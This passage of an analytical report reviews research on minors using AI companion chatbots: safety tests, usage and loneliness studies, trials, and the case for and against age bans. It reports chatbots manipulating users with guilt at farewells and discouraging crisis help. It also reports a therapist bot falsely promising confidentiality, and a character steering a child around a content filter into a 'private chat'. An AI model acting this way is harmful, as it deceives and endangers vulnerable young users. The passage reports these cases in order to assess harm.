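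General assistants did better in short exchanges. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in November, testers raised mental health problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often replied appropriately to a single clear message about a crisis, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, where they missed hints and got distracted. Education Week reported that they also typically missed signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania and eating disorders, and rarely explained the limits of their expertise. Common Sense Media found the same weakness in long conversations when it tested ChatGPT with parental controls.

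Another campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, sent ChatGPT 1,200 test prompts and received harmful content in response to more than half, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. That is a poor result for a product open to 13-year-olds, but the researchers chose the prompts to look for failures. A teenager who mostly asks about homework would see far fewer harmful responses.

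The companies have changed most of these products since the tests:

| Tester | What it tested | What counted as failure | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Character.AI and other companion apps | Sexual role-play, dangerous advice, claims to be real | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors |
| Common Sense Media | Meta AI and Meta's characters | Joining in dangerous plans, ignoring disclosures, claiming to be real, refusing support | Meta paused the characters for teenagers and revised the assistant's replies about suicide |
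| Center for Countering Digital Hate | ChatGPT, 1,200 prompts | Harmful content | OpenAI added parental controls and a teenage version |
| Common Sense Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI | Missing signs of mental illness | OpenAI and Meta added new rules and alerts for teenagers |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, over 4,000 prompts | Acting like a friend, late or missing alerts | OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec a month later |

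Teenagers who give their real birth date can no longer chat with Meta's characters or those on Character.AI, so the findings about these products are mainly evidence about whether the companies had reason to restrict them. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens are better evidence about current risk.

Meta has tested rival chatbots on a much larger scale. Hundreds of contractors posed as minors and sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI prompts about topics like self-harm and drugs, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which cites Wired. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round in August 2025, and the project ran until at least April 2026. Meta does not appear to have published the results. It could also use this method to measure how often its own chatbots fail, and publish the rate.

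### What minors type into chatbots

Researchers can partly close the gap between tests and ordinary use by looking at what minors write. Maheux and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed text that 3,363 young Americans had typed into AI apps. The data came from Aura, a monitoring app that parents install on their children's devices, and several of the researchers work for the company that sells it. The unit of analysis was one user's activity in one app on one day. Software sorted 42,355 of these app-days by theme, with human review, and one day could have several themes:

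| Theme | Share of app-days |
|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| General role-play | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like interaction | 6% |

Sexual role-play was much more common than friendly chat. It was also relatively more common among younger users than older ones, so testers' requests for it were plausible. Users typed most on days when their chats involved violence, sexual or romantic role-play, or emotional support.

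A few heavy users could account for many of the days, so the percentages do not mean that 15% of the children engaged in sexual role-play. The sample covers only families who use monitoring software and had its optional keyboard switched on, and some children presumably type less freely when they know about the monitoring. The researchers saw only the users' side of each conversation and left out chatbots inside social apps such as Meta's.

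The study also found a median of six messages per app on a day of use, which is closer to the short exchanges that assistants handled well than to the long conversations in which they failed. One user, however, sent 2,865 messages in a day. If safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, they fail mostly for a small group of heavy users, who may well be the teenagers who most need them.

### Lonelier teenagers use chatbots more

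The largest survey of minors covered 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. Of those students, 57.7% met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

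The first group's rate is almost double the second's. When the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, a sense of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork, the difference shrank to 26%. So most of the raw gap reflects other differences between the groups. But the adjusted figure could understate the harm. If chatbots make some students lonelier, and loneliness then causes emotional problems, comparing equally lonely students leaves out that harm.

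American surveys show a similar pattern. The Jed Foundation (2026) questioned more than 5,500 students in 21 schools and districts that take part in its programmes. Those who used AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely than other students to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though that history may well predate their chatbot use. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to distress or distressed students turned to AI.

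In Common Sense Media's March 2026 study of 1,204 children, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. This is weak evidence about companions, because children who used AI every day only for homework or search summaries also counted as daily users.

The same problem affects its figures on dependence. Among children who used AI, 20% expected that going a month without it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot they confide in, and others of help with their essays. A stronger sign of attachment is that a quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

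*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes dependence in more detail. The researchers sorted Reddit posts relevant to teenagers into 53 topics and describe attachment that displaced friends and disrupted schoolwork. These posts show how users experience dependence, but not how common it is, because people who feel they rely too much on a chatbot are more likely to post about it. There is even less evidence on sleep. The Ontario questionnaire covered AI use, emotional health, loneliness and mattering, according to the university. None of the survey results above measure how late-night chatting, a common worry, affects sleep.

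At least part of the link between loneliness and chatbot use probably exists because lonely people turn to chatbots. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents two transcripts in which a chatbot advised a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, saying, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the warm chatbot, 13.8% preferred the neutral one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were about twice as likely as their children to prefer the neutral one.

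The adolescents who chose the warm chatbot were moderately more anxious than those who chose the neutral one, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and their parents rated their family relationships moderately lower, by about half a standard deviation. Reading a short transcript cannot have damaged anyone's family relationships, so existing differences between the adolescents, or their earlier experience with chatbots, must explain the preference. Similarly, Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found that lonelier 18- to 24-year-olds were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people.

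These findings don't rule out the possibility that chatbots also cause distress. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who led the keystroke study, told NPR that preliminary data suggest distressed children may seek out AI, which may then make their distress worse. Either way, a parent can take nightly confiding in a chatbot as a sign that a child may be struggling. But a company deciding whether to close the chatbot needs to know whether it adds to the distress, because removing it would help only if it does.

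### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known experiment is a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

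The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four. But according to the summary in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. News reports and campaigners often cite this part of the trial, but it is not experimental evidence, because the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. As in a survey, the link may exist because lonelier people chose to talk for longer.

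*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out that the trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. Loneliness fell somewhat on average, but without such a group nobody can tell whether ChatGPT helped or participants would have felt less lonely after four weeks anyway.

The trial also does not settle the question for minors because all the participants were adults, who usually have more settled friendships than a 14-year-old and more practice at judging whom to trust. They used a general assistant, under instructions, rather than a character they had chosen. The trial lasted four weeks, which is short compared with a school year of nightly conversations. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* argues that teenagers could be more vulnerable than these adults, but it also cautions that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

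### Other experiments and long-term studies

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. This may be the most relevant trial for 16- and 17-year-olds, because the students were probably only a year or two older than the oldest teenagers affected by the bans.

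*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reported more favourable results. In its experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, while watching YouTube hardly helped, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. These results don't necessarily conflict with the UBC study, because De Freitas stressed the relief from even brief conversations, while the UBC study measured whether students were less lonely after two weeks. A chat may lift someone's mood for an evening without helping them make friends.

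Another controlled trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games the researchers used for comparison were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the claim that companions are addictive for everyone, though a few people may have become strongly attached without changing the average much.

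Longer studies observe people in ordinary life instead of assigning them to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. These findings are weak support for either side because they depend so much on the questionnaire.

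*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots more intensively at the first survey were confiding in them more at the second. People who used the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

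Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use had about 0.17 standard deviations less contact with people. Each additional standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an estimated loss of well-being through reduced contact of about 0.02 standard deviations. Few people would notice a change that small in themselves, but the average may combine many users who were unaffected with a few who withdrew from their friends.

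The study also cannot fully establish the order of events, because the researchers measured contact with people only at the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use. Someone might have turned to Character.AI because their best friend moved away between the surveys. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which describes work from the same laboratory, reports lower well-being particularly among users with few social ties who sought emotional support.

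*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese students, found that those who felt more supported by chatbots later had slightly more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. But feeling supported also directly predicted slightly less loneliness. A chatbot could plausibly comfort a shy student while also making it easier to avoid other people.

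No published trial appears to have assigned teenagers to use or go without a companion chatbot for weeks. Such a trial would be hard to justify if researchers suspect that the product is harmful, but they could randomly give teenagers who already use an assistant either a warm or a more neutral version. The study by Kim and colleagues is a first step towards this, although its participants only read someone else's conversation. Until researchers run longer trials with minors, the claims that companion chatbots harm the average teenager and that they are safe both remain unproved. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on all age groups, similarly treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented for some groups, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much chatbots cause them across a whole population.

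### Evidence that chatbots help

The evidence of benefit has the same gaps. The best-supported benefit is relief from loneliness, which De Freitas and colleagues found in their experiments. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study with a longer follow-up, in which a group that used Replika was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. But the Replika group also followed a plan that included psychological assessments and regularly sharing their emotions. The comparison group had counselling and health education instead, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the chatbot.

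Many teenagers also use AI to rehearse difficult conversations. Among the AI users surveyed by Common Sense Media, 46% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had practised conversations or social skills with it, compared with 36% of the others. Children who found it hard to make friends were also more likely to do this. These children have the most to gain from practice, but the survey cannot show whether it worked. An agreeable chatbot may help a nervous 13-year-old work out how to ask for a seat at lunch, but it does less to prepare them for a classmate's refusal.

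Chatbots may matter most to teenagers who have nobody else to ask. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that in a survey of over 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 65% did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used it. The supportive replies Meta AI gave in Common Sense Media's tests could be valuable to a teenager afraid to discuss their sexuality at home, though the chatbot failed other tests badly.

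RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told nobody. The chatbot may have let them talk about something they would otherwise have kept to themselves, or it may have made it easier not to tell a person who could have done more.

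*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a study in England that supports the first reading. Nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and the share was much higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. They generally used chatbots in addition to other sources of help, not in place of them. The share is far below RAND's, probably in part because people recall fewer cases when asked about "mental health support" than when asked about seeking advice when stressed.

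Over 90% of young users find a chatbot's advice helpful, according to Brain & Life's *How AI Impacts Youth Mental Health*. That finding deserves weight because teenagers know whether a conversation made them feel better, but they are less able to judge whether the advice was right. Common Sense Media's testers found that chatbots could sound supportive while missing signs of serious illness.

Kim and colleagues found that adolescents felt emotionally closer to the warm chatbot than to the neutral one, with average scores of 3.62 and 2.83 out of 5, but found no statistically significant difference in how helpful the two seemed. If the two are equally helpful, redesigns like OpenAI's could remove much of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend without making it less useful to an upset teenager. However, the warm chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the neutral one 3.88, a larger gap than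 the statistically significant one in trust, so a neutral manner may well make a chatbot less helpful.

### What professional and public health bodies conclude

Psychologists agree more about chatbots as therapy than about chatbots as companions. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association sees "absolutely no consensus in the field" that chatbots could replace therapy. Her statement is about replacing treatment and does not imply that a teenager should never talk to a chatbot about a bad day.

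Researchers at Arizona State University argue in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health that immediate, non-judgmental guidance could benefit teenagers' emotional development, but that without safeguards chatbots could disturb how they learn to manage human relationships (*AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026). Dr Jensen, a neurologist quoted by Brain & Life, sees a possible place for mental health chatbots under close adult supervision. She adds that the parts of the brain that handle judgment and impulse control are still developing in teenagers, which makes them easier to influence. This developmental difference is a reason to expect greater risk at 14 than at 24, but it does not measure the effect of any chatbot.

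The US Surgeon General's office has gone furthest in warning about children's use of chatbots. Its recent *Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* covers the subject, and one of its officials, Stephanie Haridopolos, called for "urgent action" at a Jed Foundation briefing in July 2026. Public health officials often act before the evidence is complete, so such a warning reflects their judgment about acceptable risk as well as their reading of the research.

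### What individual deaths can and cannot show

The deaths described in lawsuits have influenced this debate more than any survey. If the allegations are true, a chatbot said dangerous things to a particular teenager and its safeguards failed, and chat logs can be strong evidence of both. The lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, because they cover the worst cases and leave out everyone else who used the product.

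As an example with invented numbers, suppose two million teenagers use a chatbot, and one in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year even without it. That would be 200 deaths, and some of those teenagers would have talked to the chatbot about how they felt. Their families would find the conversations and reasonably ask whether the chatbot was to blame. To find out whether it raised the risk overall, researchers would have to compare the death rate among users with the rate among similar teenagers who did not use it.

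If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 20 more deaths a year, and none of the studies above could detect them. A group of 5,500 students, as in the Jed Foundation's survey, would probably have no deaths or one in a year with or without the chatbot. Even among 40,000 students, about the size of the Ontario sample, the expected number of deaths would rise only from 4 to 4.4. A study could therefore find little or no average effect on loneliness or well-being even if the chatbot had a serious effect on a very small number of users.

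If the chatbot instead lowered the risk by a tenth, 20 teenagers who would otherwise have died would be alive, and nobody would know who they were. Families do not sue over deaths that did not happen, so court records can only cover alleged harms.

Rare harm can still justify action when it is irreversible and the product has millions of users. A regulator does not need to wait for a measured death rate before requiring a chatbot to respond properly to a teenager who discloses a plan to die. Product tests can show that the chatbot fails to do so, and fixing it takes very little away from other users. Closing open-ended chat to every minor requires more evidence, because it also takes the chatbot away from those it may be helping. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI hold the records that could most reduce the uncertainty, including how often teenagers disclose a crisis, how the chatbot replies and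 whether they come back. Independent researchers would need access to those records, with the teenagers' privacy protected, to link the conversations to what happened afterwards.

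## The argument for cutting off access, and the objections to it

Since research has not shown that companion chatbots harm the average teenager, the argument for closing them to minors has to rest on more than measured harm. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Open-ended chat with AI characters puts some minors at serious risk.
2. Filters and parental supervision do not remove enough of that risk.
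3. Companies can tell minors from adults well enough.
4. Minors who lose access do not move to something worse.
5. What they lose weighs less than what they are spared.

Therefore, companies should cut off minors' access.

Compared with better filters, cutting off access prevents only the additional harm that the filters would miss, and only if minors do not encounter the same harm elsewhere.

Premise 1 is only about some minors, so it is much easier to defend than a claim about teenagers in general. Characters have repeatedly given dangerous replies to adults posing as teenagers, and real minors bring up many of the same subjects. Opponents of bans mostly accept this premise but dispute what follows from it.

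Premise 3 is harder to judge because the companies have not published their error rates. An age limit achieves little without checks. Most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but more than a third of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, conceded that somebody can always get past an age check and said the goal was to do better, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge. That goal seems good enough when a company closes one function and adults can easily appeal, but it is less convincing when the company closes whole accounts.

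### Whether filters and parents are enough

Character.AI's record is the most obvious support for premise 2. After Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, reporters at Futurism found many characters on its service devoted to suicide, some claiming to offer prevention or support. One replied as though offended when a reporter wanted to seek human help, and discouraged contacting a crisis line. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, blames the company for dealing with problems only after others had exposed them.

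A filter can also work as intended and still leave a child in a bad situation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an exchange, from a filing in the bankruptcy case, between a character presented as a 21-year-old man and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. When the exchange became sexual, Character.AI's filter blocked a message. The character then suggested moving to a private chat, although the conversation was already private.

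A filter for sex and self-harm would miss other risks, such as a reply that makes a 14-year-old feel guilty about going to bed. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or the suggestion that the user would miss something, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the study of teen-relevant Reddit posts, felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real.

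Parents can supervise their children's AI use only if they know about it. In a June 2026 YouGov survey in France, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14% of AI users in that age group said they confided in it. The survey covered 970 children aged 11 to 17, of whom probably fewer than 300 were 11 or 12, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 14 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

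The main objection to premise 2 is that Character.AI's safeguards were bad, so their failure doesn't show what good ones could do. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, prefers transparency, useful parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. De Freitas's findings fit this view, because a company could stop its characters from making users feel guilty about leaving and still keep the chat open. It could also switch off memory or limit how many evenings a week a teenager can talk to the same character. No company appears to have tested such a combination on minors and published the results.

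Supporters of a cut-off can reply that a company should run those tests before it offers the product to children. They can also point to ChatGPT for Teens, where new rules barely changed the chatbot's friendly manner. The reply is good, but it supports a pause better than a ban. If a company closes the chat because nobody has shown it can be made safe, it should reopen the chat once somebody has. Premise 2 is well supported for the characters that teenagers were using in 2025, but much less so for every character a company could build.

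### Where minors go when a service closes to them

Nobody appears to have published app download figures or counts of false birth dates that would show where minors went after Character.AI's ban or Meta's pause. The available evidence comes from developers of small rival apps, users' posts and an Australian survey about social media.

The best evidence against premise 4 comes from the developers of rival apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that after Character.AI announced its ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small companies went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said: "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit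 pages for promoting it.

Some of these services are clearly worse for a teenager than the one that closed. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect their own language models, including some without safety guardrails. Luong told the Bureau that most of the chats he had seen were romantic or sexual and that users were "on the younger side", though the service did not collect ages. Many of the dozens of platforms the Bureau reviewed check age only by asking users to tick a box.

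Larger companion services have had weak checks too. In March 2026 the Australian regulator eSafety said that none of four services it had examined had meaningful age checks, according to a statement carried by Medianet (2026). These were probably the four services it had sent legal notices in October 2025. Character.AI was one of those, so the finding may partly apply to the service that teenagers were leaving.

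The known user numbers are small compared with Character.AI's. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter about 100,000, by their developers' counts. Character.AI had up to two million self-declared minors a month. Even if every OpenCharacter user had been a minor who left Character.AI because of the ban, they would make up about 5% of that group. Many were surely adults, and some probably joined before the ban. But there are dozens of such apps, and the Bureau reports that some users went to large uncensored services.

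If teenagers ran chatbots on their home computers, no company would check their age or alert a parent. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users have formed communities where they teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Few teenagers probably do this, because it takes more patience than downloading an app, but those most attached to their chatbots have the strongest reason to try.

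The closest thing to a measurement comes from Australia, which in December 2025 began requiring social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the change and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The children who still had one gave these reasons, among others, and could choose several:

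| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
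| They used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |

Most of these children had stayed where they were, though the share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and Reddit use rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. The children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often. This offers some support for premise 4, since losing one online service did not send many of them to chatbots. But a teenager is more likely to look for a new chatbot after losing a chatbot than after losing Instagram. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the changes may have happened anyway.

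An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on where minors go. Suppose 100,000 minors use a character service and 1 in 1,000 suffers serious harm from it each year, which makes 100 cases. The company then closes the chat to minors:

| What minors do after the cut-off | Number | Yearly risk per 1,000 | Cases of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop talking to characters | 70,000 | 0 | 0 |
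| Stay by claiming to be adults | 20,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Move to a service with fewer safeguards | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 90 |

Seven in ten minors stop, but the number of cases falls only from 100 to 90, because those who remain lose the protections designed for teenagers. If only 5,000 moved to the riskier service and the other 5,000 stopped, the total would be 65. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the cut-off, because it assumes that everyone faced the same risk at the start. The most attached teenagers may be both the most vulnerable and the least likely to stop.

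Supporters can answer that a bar may refuse to serve a 15-year-old without proving that every other bar will do the same. That is a sound defence of a company that closes its own product, but a legislator who wants to reduce harm to children would also have to make sure that small apps follow the same rules. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was investigating one larger companion service over its age checks when the Bureau published its report in June 2026. Premise 4 is plausible for teenagers who used characters casually, but it is unproved for those who depended on them, and the developers' accounts give reason to doubt it.

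### What teenagers said they lost

Almost all the recorded reactions are to Character.AI's ban, not Meta's pause. Olga Lopez, aged 13, said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* reports that another teenager used the app for comfort when unable to talk to friends or a therapist. A third wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," in a post that Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) took from the Wall Street Journal. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* puts traffic to Character.AI's website at about 184 million visits a month at the time, and teenagers who did not mind losing access had little reason to post.

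The Reddit study gives a wider view, although its researchers used software to guess which posts came from teenagers. Some users accepted that younger people needed protection but objected to losing access entirely. They wanted the company to block sexual material but still allow comfort and creative writing, or at least to give them time to adjust. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because of their age. Others described uses that are hard to replace, such as trying out different pronouns in private or practising before telling a crush how they felt.

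Many teenagers also used Character.AI to make things. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) groups young people's use of the service into emotional comfort, fun and working out who they are. Users, many of them young, had created more than 10 million characters, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), first published by The Conversation. A 16-year-old who wrote characters for other people to talk to lost a hobby, even if they had never confided in a chatbot. Character.AI's Stories format replaces part of that hobby.

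Character.AI said it was "deeply sorry" to remove the chats and acknowledged that most teenagers had used them within its content rules. This counts against premise 5, because most of the teenagers who lost access had done nothing the company considered a problem.

The usual defence of cutting off access is that a death can't be reversed, while a teenager can find another hobby or another way to practise a difficult conversation. If even a few deaths are at stake, many small losses may be worth accepting. But some of the losses may not be small. A teenager with nobody else to confide in might lose the one thing that made them feel better, which could also be dangerous.

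Supporters could reply that such a teenager can still turn to a general assistant. But an assistant that gives the same comfort may also create the same dependence. The cut-off does less harm when teenagers can easily find a substitute, but it also protects them less. Premise 5 is therefore most convincing when the substitute is better than the companion chatbot, such as a friend, a counsellor or an assistant that reliably steers them towards people.

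### Ending an attachment

A cut-off is meant most of all to protect the teenagers who are most attached to a character, but it is also most likely to hurt those teenagers at first. One user in the Reddit study had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. If a brief outage can cause that, a permanent closure could cause greater distress. Supporters of a cut-off can read the same post as evidence that the user depended on the chatbot too much. Both readings can be right, and together they support ending access carefully.

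A Chinese government ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026, and some users then described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Their reports don't show how long such grief lasts or how often it becomes serious.

Research reviewed in the Reddit study recommends that when a companion service ends, users get notice, support during the transition, and a history they can take with them. Character.AI partly met these standards by phasing out minors' chats and letting minors reread them afterwards. By October 2026 users could also export their data, and *An Update on Character.ai* linked to support resources for anyone upset by the bankruptcy. Exporting now matters more for minors because the company has said it will not transfer their accounts to the new owner.

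Meta ended access less carefully, at least in public. It gave no exact date for the pause, so a teenager could not know which conversation would be the last. The possibility that the characters will return may soften the loss, but it may also leave an attached user waiting for a character that never comes back or comes back with a different personality.

A company could reduce the harm by closing the chats to new minors immediately and reducing existing heavy users' access gradually over a longer period. But the teenagers at greatest risk would then keep access the longest. For most of them, the risk of a few extra weeks with a daily limit seems acceptable, but not for a teenager whose chats already show signs of a crisis. That teenager needs a person to step in quickly.

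### Privacy

Paige Collings and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object to age limits because enforcing them requires everyone to prove their age. In an article republished on Techdirt in July 2026, they argue that no reliable method of checking age protects privacy. They were writing about Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, but the argument also applies to chatbots. One user in the Reddit study left a platform rather than submit to a face check because they feared hackers or being identified.

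This is an objection to the words "well enough" in premise 3. A company may identify minors accurately and still ask too much of adults. Age prediction only partly resolves this, because it spares most adults a face or document check but analyses their behaviour instead.

Privacy is also a reason to keep minors away from these products. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company later put its users' chat histories up for sale. Seewa AI promised that conversations would stay between the user and the companion, but Campo could read all of them. An adult who takes a selfie for an age check reveals much less than a teenager who spends a year confiding in a character, though the adult gives up that information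 for someone else's benefit.

### Speech and parents' authority

Collings and York also argue that age limits cut young people off from information and from other people. Character.AI made a related argument in court, that its users have a right to receive a chatbot's replies. Minors in the United States have constitutional speech rights of their own, which the Supreme Court relied on in 2011 when it struck down a California law against selling them violent video games.

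But those rights restrict the government, not private companies. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that the First Amendment protects a company's choice of whom it talks with. On this view, Character.AI was exercising its own rights when it closed the chats, while a law such as the proposed GUARD Act would have to survive a court challenge. A person can accept all five premises and still think the government should not require companies to cut off minors' access.

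The speech objection also has a moral form, which applies to companies and disputes premise 5. Teenagers who are working out their sexuality or writing fiction have an interest in being able to do so, no matter who takes away the means. How much a cut-off harms that interest depends on what other means they still have. They can still write stories and ask a general assistant about almost anything, so losing one kind of character restricts their expression much less than a social media ban would.

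Ambrose wants policymakers to give parents more power instead of cutting children off from useful tools. Neither Meta's pause nor Character.AI's ban let parents make exceptions. This objection is again about premise 5, but mainly about who should do the weighing. It also conflicts with premise 2, because it depends on parents being able to supervise well enough.

The French survey is evidence against relying on parental authority, since parents cannot exercise it over something they do not know about. But restrictions can also leave parents knowing less. In the Australian survey, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the age limit took effect. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the matter, and some children may have become more secretive.

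A company could block teenagers from using AI characters unless a parent gives permission. Under Meta's plan of October 2025, by contrast, characters would have been available unless a parent blocked them. Requiring permission would respect parents' authority and allow exceptions, while still protecting most other teenagers, including those whose parents are not paying attention. But it would not help teenagers who need support because their parents will not give it, and some parents would agree without looking closely.

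### The objection that the limits are too weak

Other critics think companies have done too little. Megan Garcia called Character.AI's age verification "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government. She supports keeping minors away from these chatbots, so her objection is to premise 3. Josh Golin of Fairplay, who wants Meta to end all chatbots for minors, accepts the case for closing the characters but thinks it also applies to the assistant.

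Opponents of bans say that closing one service achieves little if minors move to another. Supporters of stronger limits agree, and conclude that the rules should cover every service. Rowan Ferguson of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British campaign group, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that government action must include AI chatbots and not stop at measures such as a social media ban. Galissaire reports that the European Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act, presented in September 2026, would set a minimum age for social media but take a different approach to chatbots and companions.

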